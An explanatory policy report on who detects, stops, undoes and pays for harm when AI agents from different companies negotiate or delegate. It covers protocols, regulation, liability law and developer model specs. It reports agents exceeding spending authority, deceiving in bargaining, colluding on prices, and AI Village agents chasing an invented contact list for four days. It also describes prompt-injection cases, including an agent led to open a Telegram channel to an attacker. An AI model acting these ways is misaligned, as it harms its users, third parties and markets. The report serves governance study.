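# Who intervenes when AI agents from different developers interact unsafely

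## The parties when agents from separate companies deal with each other

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or company. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model. Other software turns the model's output into actions, such as running a search or sending a message, and feeds back the results so that the model can choose the next step. Many companies first used agents for internal work like writing code. Some now let their agents deal with outsiders too, including what may be another agent that a different developer built and a different company runs.

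Each company controls only its own agent, so if the two agents interact in a way that harms somebody, it is not obvious whose job it is to step in. The harm can be as ordinary as an order that nobody approved, or it can reach people outside the deal, for example when sellers' agents push up prices across a market. An interaction between agents is unsafe if it causes or threatens harm to a party, a third person or a market.

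### A purchase of servers

Suppose an IT manager asks their firm's purchasing agent to find a good offer on server hardware, with a spending limit of $20,000. On an online marketplace, the agent meets a sales agent run by a supplier and built by a different developer. The two agents exchange offers for a few days and agree on quantity, price and delivery. The purchasing agent then pays with the firm's card.

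Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, describe nearly the same purchase but add a mistake in the agent's spending limit. During the negotiation, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the firm's access-management system, which records what each employee and program may do. But the agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

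Companies can already use AI agents as buyers, as in this example. In November 2026, Amazon began letting companies give an agent a budget for buying business software on its marketplace and set rules for which purchases need a person's approval, according to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026). An executive at Vanta, a compliance-software company, told Shao that agents would come to make small, high-volume purchases alone, while people would stay involved in deals of seven figures and up. A server order of this size is well below seven figures.

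Sellers have been slower than buyers to use agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few of them deliberately connected agents to one another, and that agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers are still represented by people. Negotiation with agents on both sides is therefore a short step beyond current practice.

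### What each party can see and do

The user is the person whose instructions the agent carries out, in this purchase the IT manager. The manager knows best what the firm wants, but sees only the parts of the negotiation that the agent reports or that come up for review under the firm's approval rules. The manager can change the instructions or reject a purchase submitted for approval.

The deployer is the company that puts an agent to work. Here that is the buying firm; when a consumer uses a shopping assistant, the deployer is often the company offering it. The buying firm holds its agent's logs and controls its permissions. It can require approval above a certain price, narrow what the agent may do, or cut off its access. But it cannot inspect the sales agent's design or instructions. The supplier is also a deployer. It has the same powers over the sales agent and cannot inspect the purchasing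 agent's design or instructions.

Each deployer relies on a developer, the company that built the agent or the model inside it. The developer strongly influences how its agents tend to behave but may know very little about any one deal. If the firm reaches the model over the developer's servers, the text of the negotiation passes through those servers, and the developer could in principle screen it or suspend the account. Even then, the developer would not know about the $10,000 limit unless someone had put it in the agent's instructions. If the firm runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer sees none of the negotiation or the instructions.

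The platform is the marketplace, whose operator sets the terms for taking part. The operator can see the agents' messages as long as they talk through the marketplace's channels. It can also see the many other deals running at the same time, which neither company can. It can delay an order, suspend an agent or require a message format. It cannot see the private instructions that either company gives its agent.

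The payment network, which comes in last, includes several companies. AP2, a proposed open protocol for payments by agents, gives them separate roles. A credential provider checks that the agent may use the card, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the card may pay for this order. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment. Any of them can challenge the transaction and send the user to a trusted screen, such as a banking app, to confirm it. The transaction may also carry a signal that an agent made the purchase. But AP2 limits each company to the data it needs for its role, so the bank cannot see several days of haggling.

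The marketplace and the bank could each hold up the mistaken purchase, but to them it looks like an ordinary sale because the corrected limit is in the buying firm's access system.

### What passes between the agents

Much of this traffic uses two protocols, which are published sets of message formats and rules that let software from different developers work together.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a scheme in which developers expose data through "servers" and AI applications connect to them as "clients". The purchasing agent might use MCP to search the marketplace's catalogue or look up the firm's budget. A request names the tool and supplies the inputs. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's July 2026 release post, describes a version in which each request also carries the client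 software's name and capabilities, so a server can handle it without remembering earlier requests. A tool can reply that it needs something more, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The maintainers report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits.

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, connects an agent to another agent. Google released it in April 2025, and in August 2026 it joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation, a body that hosts open standards for agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects:

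- an agent card, a file that lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in;
- a message, made up of text, files or structured data;
- a task, meaning a piece of work with an ID and a current state, such as "working" or "completed";
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

In the server purchase, the purchasing agent reads the supplier's card and sends a message asking for a price. The sales agent opens a task. If it needs a delivery date, it sets the task to "input required" and waits. The sales agent returns the finished quote as an artifact.

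The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and one task often involves both. The sales agent may well query the supplier's stock database through MCP while it prepares the quote. The purchasing agent cannot tell because, as Ghumare explains, A2A keeps the other agent's model, memory, tools and plan hidden. This lets companies do business without opening their systems to each other, but it also means the buyer cannot check through A2A whether the sales agent's statements about stock are true.

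A2A also limits when a client can cancel a task. The client can ask to cancel a task that is still under way, but a request to cancel a completed one returns an error. A buyer who has second thoughts after the deal has closed must therefore seek a remedy elsewhere.

### Detecting, stopping, undoing and paying

The question "who intervenes?" covers four duties. Someone has to detect the unsafe interaction, someone has to stop it, and someone may have to undo its effects. Someone also has to pay for the loss, and that can be a company that never had a chance to intervene.

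The buying firm can most easily detect the mistake in the server purchase, because it alone holds the corrected limit. It would have to compare that limit with the offer at the moment of commitment, and Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated check before any privileged action. If a supplier's agent were instead running the same trick on fifty buyers, each buyer would see one slightly odd deal, and the marketplace would be the first to see a pattern.

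More parties can stop the purchase. The firm could revoke the agent's authority, but only if the signal reaches the agent in time, which it doesn't in the example. The marketplace could hold every large order for a cooling-off period, and the bank could decline the card. When both sides are automated, the deal can close before any person reacts, so someone must build in the pause beforehand.

The buyer can undo the purchase only if the supplier cooperates or a third party with authority over the supplier steps in. By the time the manager notices, the supplier may have set stock aside, shipped the servers or committed its own subcontractors. To reverse any of that, the buyer has to negotiate, use a dispute procedure or go to court, all of which happen at human speed. In Reid and colleagues' example, the practical route is the marketplace's dispute process.

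Who pays is the least settled of the four. The buying firm might have to pay for the servers, or the card network might reverse the payment through its dispute process, known as a chargeback, and leave the supplier with the loss. The AP2 specification lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the payment network and the payment processor as parties that could be liable for an erroneous transaction. It provides evidence, chiefly signed records of what the user authorised, but leaves the liability rules to the payment networks. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs AWS Marketplace, told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails. It is less clear what happens when a buyer sets a limit and the agent ignores it.

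A proposal can handle one of these duties well and not address another. For example, a card network can refund the buyer without noticing the mistake or preventing the next one.

### How much governance the companies share

Who can perform each duty depends heavily on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

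Under singular governance, one company governs every agent. If the purchasing agent and the sales agent belonged to the same company, that company could read both sets of logs and switch off either agent. But full control does not guarantee quick intervention. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which one operator runs models from several developers in a shared digital environment, an OpenAI model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and they stopped only when a human intervened.

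Under federated governance, several companies put agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework, as in the server purchase. The contractual part of the framework covers matters such as conduct and disputes, and the technical part includes message formats, shared identity systems and monitoring. Each company still governs its own agent, while the marketplace governs interactions between agents. Neither the buyer nor the supplier, acting alone, can impose a cooling-off period on the whole marketplace or monitor all its agents for suspicious patterns.

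Open environments have no common authority. The server purchase could move into one without anyone at the firm deciding that it should. The sales agent might send a link and propose finishing the deal on another site, and the purchasing agent might follow it. The marketplace could then no longer hold the order, and its dispute process might not apply. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape" and cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, in which planted instructions led an agent to open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram. A company whose agent operates in the open can restrict it to a few harmless actions, or have it deal only with agents that meet some voluntary standard. It cannot make strangers' agents carry verified identities, and no single operator can halt a failure spreading across many services. If the firm still pays by card,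 its bank may be the only outside party that can still block the deal, by refusing the payment.

A company can also misjudge which setting it is in. It may see its customer-service agent as a purely internal system because it built the agent for human callers, but a customer can have their own agent make the call.

### Kinds of unsafe interaction, and whether anyone is at fault

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, notes that none of these failures is entirely new. With agents they happen faster and at greater scale, and people get fewer chances to catch them. The main kinds differ in whether anyone is to blame. The last column is a judgement based on the mechanisms Reid and colleagues describe.

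| Kind | What goes wrong | Is a party at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread terms | The two agents attach different meanings to a word such as "deadline", and each acts on its own reading | Possibly none |
| Unauthorised deal | An agent commits its company to something outside its authority | Usually, often the company whose controls failed |
| Spreading malicious instructions | Text from an attacker takes over one agent, which passes it on to others | Yes, the attacker, if anyone can find them |
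| Deceptive bargaining | An agent misstates its position, for example by claiming to have finished a job | Yes, the deceiving side, though perhaps no person told the agent to lie |
| Collusion | Sellers' agents settle on prices above the competitive level | Yes if they agree openly; possibly none if each only adapts to the other's prices |
| Market instability | Many agents react to the same signal at once, and demand or prices swing | Usually none |

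Malicious instructions always start with someone or something, but they spread through companies that are both victims and carriers. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A company whose agent read one of those posts and passed it on did not write the attack, but it might have caught it with a simple filter on incoming text. Researchers have also produced collusion in simulations with language-model agents that nobody told to collude. The companies running the agents profit from collusion, so they have little incentive to look for it.

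Market instability is the clearest case of harm in which no one is at fault, since each agent does what its user wants. Suppose one energy retailer cuts its price slightly and thousands of consumers' agents switch to it on the same day. The retailer raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all leave for the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too.

Reid and colleagues call this situation diffuse causation and distinguish it from ordinary failures of evidence, in which a decisive error exists but the logs are incomplete, or the logs are complete but the error is hard to pick out. Better record-keeping helps with both of those problems. Under diffuse causation, there is no decisive error, and the participating agents produce the outcome together. Each company might inspect its own agent and find it working as intended. A rule that makes the party at fault pay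 therefore cannot be applied.

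## The case for holding each deploying company responsible for its own agent

The most direct approach is to make each company responsible for its own agent. In the server purchase, the buyer would answer for its purchasing agent's mistakes and the supplier for its sales agent's. Neither could avoid the consequences by pointing out that no employee had approved the deal.

The firm decided to let software buy its hardware, chose this agent and gave it a company card with a spending limit. The firm can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, and it holds the agent's logs. It also keeps the savings when the agent bargains well. If other people had to cover the losses, the firm would have little reason to pay for safeguards and might give its agent work it cannot yet do reliably.

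This kind of responsibility also makes trade easier. A supplier that takes an order from a firm's human buyer does not normally ask to see the buyer's job description, because it knows that the firm is responsible for the order. If the firm is equally responsible for its agent's orders, the supplier can deal with an agent that it cannot inspect. If the agent failed because of a flaw in its model, the firm could try to recover its loss from the developer, and the supplier would not have to wait for the outcome of that dispute.

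### What UK regulators expect of companies that use agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has adopted much of this view. In March 2026 it told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises them to test an agent before deploying it, have a person check its decisions regularly and fix problems quickly, especially if it deals with large numbers of people. For example, if an agent that processes refunds sometimes overlooks a shop's extended returns period, the shop should catch the error by reviewing the agent's exchanges with customers, and then correct the agent's prompts. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate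 its customers.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, takes the same position on personal data. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reported in October that the regulator had warned companies they remain responsible for protecting data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

Both regulators belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 the four issued a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for individual members of the public. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as explaining how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. According to JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic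 AI*, the regulators said in an earlier DRCF paper that an organisation's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous its agents are.

On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers with an update on their joint work and what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). They expect firms, among other things, to talk to them before launch, and *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open". Early contact matters because a regulator can ask for changes to an agent's permissions much more easily before thousands of people are using it.

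The FCA followed on 24 November with the most detailed expectations of the four. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI system or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks that creates and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that the firm must establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. For example, a customer might approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits.

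A company whose agent gives financial advice, arranges credit or provides payment services may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Business Quarter notes that an app that only presents financial information can come under regulation when its maker adds new functions. The FCA says it will intervene if companies offer regulated services without authorisation.

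The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank should work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so. This goes further than making each company responsible for its own agent, because the bank also has to pay attention to the customer's agent. If the supplier in the server purchase had been under a similar duty, it might have asked for the purchasing agent's current spending limit before closing the deal.

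But the supplier has no such duty. The CMA's guidance and the joint statement mainly protect consumers, and the FCA's expectations concern financial services. Two companies trading servers must rely largely on their contract and general law.

### Contracts that agents make

In the US, the purchasing agent's order would probably bind the buying firm. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Under the act, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. The drafters explain in their official comment that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

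The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 supports the same result. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether an action is attributable depends on other law, so the buying firm could argue that it never authorised a price above $10,000. But a company usually has to honour a deal made by a human representative if it gave the other side good reason to believe that the representative had authority. A firm that sends an agent to a marketplace with a company card has arguably given suppliers such a reason, and the supplier in this case had no way of knowing about the $10,000 limit.

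The model law does let some people cancel mistaken deals. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website can cancel if the seller's system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule does not help the firm in the server purchase, because it protects individuals who make errors while dealing with a company's software, and no individual dealt with the sales agent.

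A different rule applies if two companies have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors in their messages. If only one company follows the procedure, it can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. This rule does not help the firm either, because its purchasing agent's acceptance reached the supplier exactly as sent. The firm would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which seldom releases a party from a one-sided error unless the other side knew or should have known about it. The firm would most likely have to pay for the servers. This is hard on a manager who corrected the limit before the deal closed, but the result is predictable, and the firm could have prevented the loss by having its agent check the limit again.

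### Harm to people outside the deal

Contract law does little for someone who never agreed to deal with an agent. If such a person sues in California, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences, such as disputing that their system caused the harm, arguing that nobody could have foreseen it or blaming another company for a share of it. The injured person still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong.

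Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, took a similar position in September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool and said nobody would ask what to do about the tool when it did what someone told it to do. The comparison works less well when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Some laws also depend on what a person intended, and the law professor Paul Ohm testified at a Senate hearing the following week that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents for this reason. The main federal statute requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. If a purchasing agent broke into a supplier's stock database on its own initiative, it might be difficult to show that anyone at the buying firm had intended the break-in.

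In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing private law can generally deal with harms from AI, according to Freshfields (2026). The group's earlier draft was more cautious about individual cases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* summarises the group's view that liability in negligence for physical harm depends heavily on the facts, partly because an AI system may pursue its objective in a way that a reasonable programmer would have found hard to predict.

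### EU duties for deployers and manufacturers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Most deployer duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The deployer of such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, they would not apply to the server purchase, because ordinary hardware purchases are not on the Act's high-risk list.

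The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive. Member states must write the new version into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

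Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used professionally. It might cover an agent that deleted somebody's family photographs, but it would not cover one that paid too much for a company's servers. The directive also does not normally apply to a company that merely deploys another company's agent, unless that company modifies the agent substantially. It therefore only partly supports the case for deployer responsibility, because it holds someone responsible for the software, but usually the developer.

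### Singapore's framework and the question it leaves open

In January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for companies that deploy AI agents, whether they build the agents or buy them, and it issued a revised version in May. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), describes measures a company should take before and while it uses an agent. The company should choose suitable tasks, limit the agent's powers and set checkpoints at which a person has to approve the next step. It should also test the agent, restrict it to approved services and train the people who use it. Restricting agents to approved services would help when agents from different companies interact. For example, a purchasing agent that could reach only an approved marketplace could not follow a sales agent's link to another site.

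IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says that humans remain accountable but acknowledges that they cannot continuously oversee every agent's work at scale. It is somewhat more realistic than the CMA's advice to keep a person checking that the agent's decisions are correct. A firm with one refund agent can probably follow that advice, but a firm whose agents make thousands of small purchases a day can review only a sample, or only the purchases above a certain price.

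The framework does not determine who pays. At its launch, the minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability when an agent carries out a task wrongly (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*), although she stressed that consumer protection law still applied. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which publishes the framework, then put the question to a working group of more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry. The group's discussion paper, IMDA (2026), leaves open who should bear the loss if an agent departs from its instructions despite a company's safeguards. The paper makes no policy recommendations (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*, 2026).

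The British law firm Pinsent Masons also considers it unclear whether the consumer, the agent's developer, the payment company or the merchant is liable for a faulty purchase by an agent. This does not really conflict with the UK regulators' statements, because a regulator can hold a company responsible for obeying the rules before the courts have decided which company bears a particular loss.

### A chain of three companies

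In 2026 Anita Srinivasan argued on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that emerging law assumes a single agent. AB 316, the AI Act and much legal writing presume that a person authorises a particular system to act and that a court can identify its developer. When one agent picks others to help with a task, nobody has chosen that combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know which others took part.

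Suppose company X is installing servers in a data centre that it shares with other tenants. X's agent asks company Y's agent to plan the power supply, and Y's agent gets the servers' power consumption from company Z's agent. Z's agent sends the average consumption, but Y's agent takes it for the maximum and plans a circuit that is too small. X's agent orders that circuit. On a busy day the circuit fails and damages another tenant's equipment. Z's figure was accurate, Y's plan suited the figure as Y's agent understood it, and X's agent ordered what the plan specified. The tenant wants somebody to pay for the damage.

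Srinivasan applies three legal doctrines to a chain of this kind. One is the component-parts doctrine in US product liability law, which separates the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. The assembler is liable for defects in the whole product. The maker of a sound part is generally not liable for a dangerous product that someone else built with it, unless the maker played a substantial role in fitting the part into the design. The doctrine depends on someone having selected the parts in advance. X selected neither Y nor Z. Its agent found Y's during the job, and Y's agent found Z's. A court could still treat X as the assembler, but X would then be liable for a product whose parts it never specified. If the court did not treat X as the assembler, Y and Z could each claim to have supplied a sound part, and the tenant would have no assembler to sue.

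Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, a rule known as *respondeat superior*. Srinivasan objects that the rule requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authorisation breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's. Courts are less strict with human employees, and sometimes make employers pay even for conduct they had forbidden. If courts applied the rule to software, X would have trouble avoiding liability for its own agent. The tenant would find it much harder to hold X liable for Y's or Z's agent, because a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. The tenant would also have to identify a wrong for which some company is responsible, and none of the three agents did anything plainly careless.

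AB 316 does not resolve this. According to Srinivasan, the statute does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But its wording seems to deny that defence to all three, since each developed or used an AI system. They still keep their other defences, so X can blame Y's plan, Y can blame Z's ambiguous figure, and Z can reply that the figure was right.

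The tenant might instead sue all three together. If several companies' wrongs combine to cause one harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares. Srinivasan accepts that this could work in theory but doubts that a victim could show what each company contributed, because most systems keep no record of what agents pass to one another. Many US states have also limited joint liability, so that a defendant may owe only its own share of the damages. California, for instance, keeps joint liability for economic losses but not for harms such as pain and suffering.

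Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired toward a third, who was hit in the eye and could not tell whose shot had hit him. California's supreme court held both liable unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot. But both hunters had been careless. The tenant would first have to show that X, Y and Z had all been careless, which is the point in dispute.

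### Srinivasan's proposals

Srinivasan asks lawmakers to require a record of each handoff showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. She also wants a common identity standard that ties each agent to its developer, because a log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes. Finally, she wants lawmakers to decide how to divide liability when agents from several developers combine without a person's approval. They could choose joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility.

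The presumption would help the tenant most. X developed the agent that started the chain, so X would be liable unless it could show that someone else was responsible. The tenant could sue one known company without first reconstructing the exchange between the agents. X would also have a reason to keep good records and to choose carefully which agents its own agent may call.

The presumption has weaknesses too. To rebut it, X may need records that only Y and Z hold. It also applies to the developer rather than the deployer. X is both here, but if a small business had bought X's agent off the shelf, X would be presumed responsible even if the business had removed every approval step. And the presumption fits trade less well than delegation, because some dealings have no orchestrating agent. In the server purchase, the purchasing agent and the sales agent bargain with each other, and neither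 assigns work to the other.

### Whether contracts and joint liability can fill the gap

A defender of deployer responsibility can reply that X chose to let its agent contact companies it had no agreement with, even though nobody at X chose Y and Z specifically. X could have restricted the agent to companies that had signed an agreement. Such an agreement could define "power consumption," require records and insurance, and specify who compensates whom. Under joint liability, an outsider such as the tenant would collect from whichever company could pay, and the three companies would divide the bill under their contracts. The EU's new directive already makes companies jointly liable when several of them are responsible for the same damage.

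This reply is strong where the companies know one another and have similar bargaining power, but many technology agreements make the customer bear the risk of what an agent does, according to *Agentic AI*, a February 2026 briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. Suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, and many contracts also state that customers should not rely on its output. A small business that accepts these terms is fully responsible for its agent, as the regulators intend, but it may have little chance of recovering anything from the developer whose model failed.

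Contracts also have to cover every company in the chain. X may have an agreement with Y, but Y's agent can call Z's without X's knowledge. X's approved list works only if Y keeps one as well.

Joint liability ordinarily applies only to companies that are each liable for the harm. How often that happens depends on the standard of liability. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* describes standards ranging from strict liability, which requires no carelessness, to liability only for intentional wrongs. Under a negligence standard, the tenant could lose against all three companies. If each deployer were strictly liable for harm its agent helped cause, the tenant would have a good claim against at least X and Y. But even strict liability requires proof that a given agent contributed. When thousands of agents shift demand in the same market, each deployer can say that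 the outcome would have been the same without its agent.

### What the deployer must do at the time, and what the law settles later

Most of these rules deal with paying for the loss, but a few require the deployer to detect or stop something while it is happening.

| Rule | What the deployer must do during the event | What the rule settles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law, as the CMA explains it | Monitor the agent and correct it quickly | Fines and possible compensation for consumers |
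| FCA expectations | Keep real-time controls over the agent and support customers | Who answers for the failure: the firm and its senior managers |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest | Monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a risk, and inform the provider and authorities | Penalties for breaching these duties |
| Singapore's framework (guidance) | Have a person approve significant steps | Nothing on who pays |
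| US rules on electronic contracts | Nothing | Whether the deal binds the parties, and when an individual can cancel it |
| AB 316 | Nothing | Which defence a company may not use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing | When a manufacturer pays for an individual's loss |

Liability after the event can still change what companies do beforehand. A buying firm that knows it must pay for an unauthorised order has a reason to make its agent recheck the spending limit before closing a deal. This incentive is strongest when the firm suffers the loss itself or can expect a claim. It is weaker when many people each lose too little to make suing worthwhile, or when victims cannot tell whose agent was involved.

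Undoing a deal gets the least attention. The US rule on errors lets some individuals cancel, and UK consumer law gives shoppers rights to return goods, but neither helps a company whose agent bought from another company's agent.

The duties to detect and stop also apply almost entirely to the deployer's own agent. The FCA comes closest to an exception when it asks firms to find out what a customer's agent may do. Under the AI Act, a deployer that suspends a risky system has to tell the provider and the authorities, but not the companies whose agents were dealing with it. If the supplier noticed that the purchasing agent was making strange offers, it might warn the buying firm to keep a customer, but none of these rules would require it to.

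## The case for relying on the agent and its developer

The main reason to rely on the agent itself is that it could intervene early, even though the law gives a supplier little reason to warn a buyer whose purchasing agent is making strange offers. The two agents handle every message in the negotiation, days before the marketplace receives an order or the bank receives a payment request. If either recognised a problem, it could question its user or decline the deal within seconds.

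The agent's developer can also train its model to reject a common trick, which protects every company that uses the new version, whereas a buying firm that tightens its own agent's settings protects only itself. If customers use the model for fraud, the developer can suspend them.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to start with the agent that receives a message. It uses Promise Theory, which describes systems whose parts make their own decisions. The theory's basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. A sender cannot guarantee a result because the receiver may decline to act, so whoever accepts something and acts on it is responsible. In the data-centre example, company Y's agent mistook an average power figure for a maximum. On this account, the agent was responsible for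 accepting the figure, and Y, as its owner, was ultimately responsible for the agent.

The weakness of this account is that Y's agent saw nothing that seemed to need checking. An agent can refuse a bad offer or question a doubtful figure only if it recognises the problem, and whether it does depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

### What developers tell their models about other agents

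*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes Claude's "principals" (Anthropic, the deployer and the user), whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else in a conversation. An agent negotiating for somebody else is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude.

Claude does not have to follow such an agent's instructions, but should treat them as information to consider in light of what its principals want. It should be courteous to an agent that is courteous in return, and may become suspicious of one that shows ill intent. Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Claude and the sales agent tells it to finish the deal on another website. Claude should treat this as a proposal and compare it with the IT manager's instructions. If the manager never mentioned other websites,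 Claude has to use its own judgement.

The constitution also says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. A sales agent that follows these rules would not invent a rival bidder, but it would have no duty to tell the buyer that the same servers are available for less elsewhere.

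OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own fundamental rules first, then instructions from the company that built the application, then those from the user. Text returned by a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. A message from another party's agent would usually reach the model as this kind of text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask before making that change, even though the user told it to follow the page.

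OpenAI published a newer edition of the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and puts more emphasis on judgement where instructions do not cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to what came before in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Negotiations produce many difficult cases, such as a supplier's claim that a price expires in an hour.

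Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A purchasing agent that could get the servers only by exceeding its limit would therefore have to come back without them. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

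### An agent that refuses is not an enforcer

Suppose the purchasing agent discovers that the supplier is defrauding several buyers. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, it could refuse the deal and tell the IT manager why, but it could not report the supplier on its own initiative. OpenAI prohibited its models from adopting the goal of enforcing laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. The company monitors for misuse itself and may refer a case to the police after human review, but only if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, so it would not refer a case about an overpriced server order.

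This restraint is reasonable because an agent sees only its own side of a deal and can misread an innocent one. If agents reported suspected fraud on their own initiative, a dishonest supplier could also plant evidence to get a competitor suspended. But the restraint means that an agent's good judgement mostly protects its own user, and the next buyer gets no warning about the supplier. A deployer could change this by instructing its agent to report suspicious offers to the marketplace.

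### How well training works against manipulation

These documents describe what developers want, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match. The best-studied way to make a model depart from its instructions is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI has trained models on tasks where more trusted and less trusted sources give conflicting instructions, and reports that this made the models better at resisting instructions planted in tool outputs.

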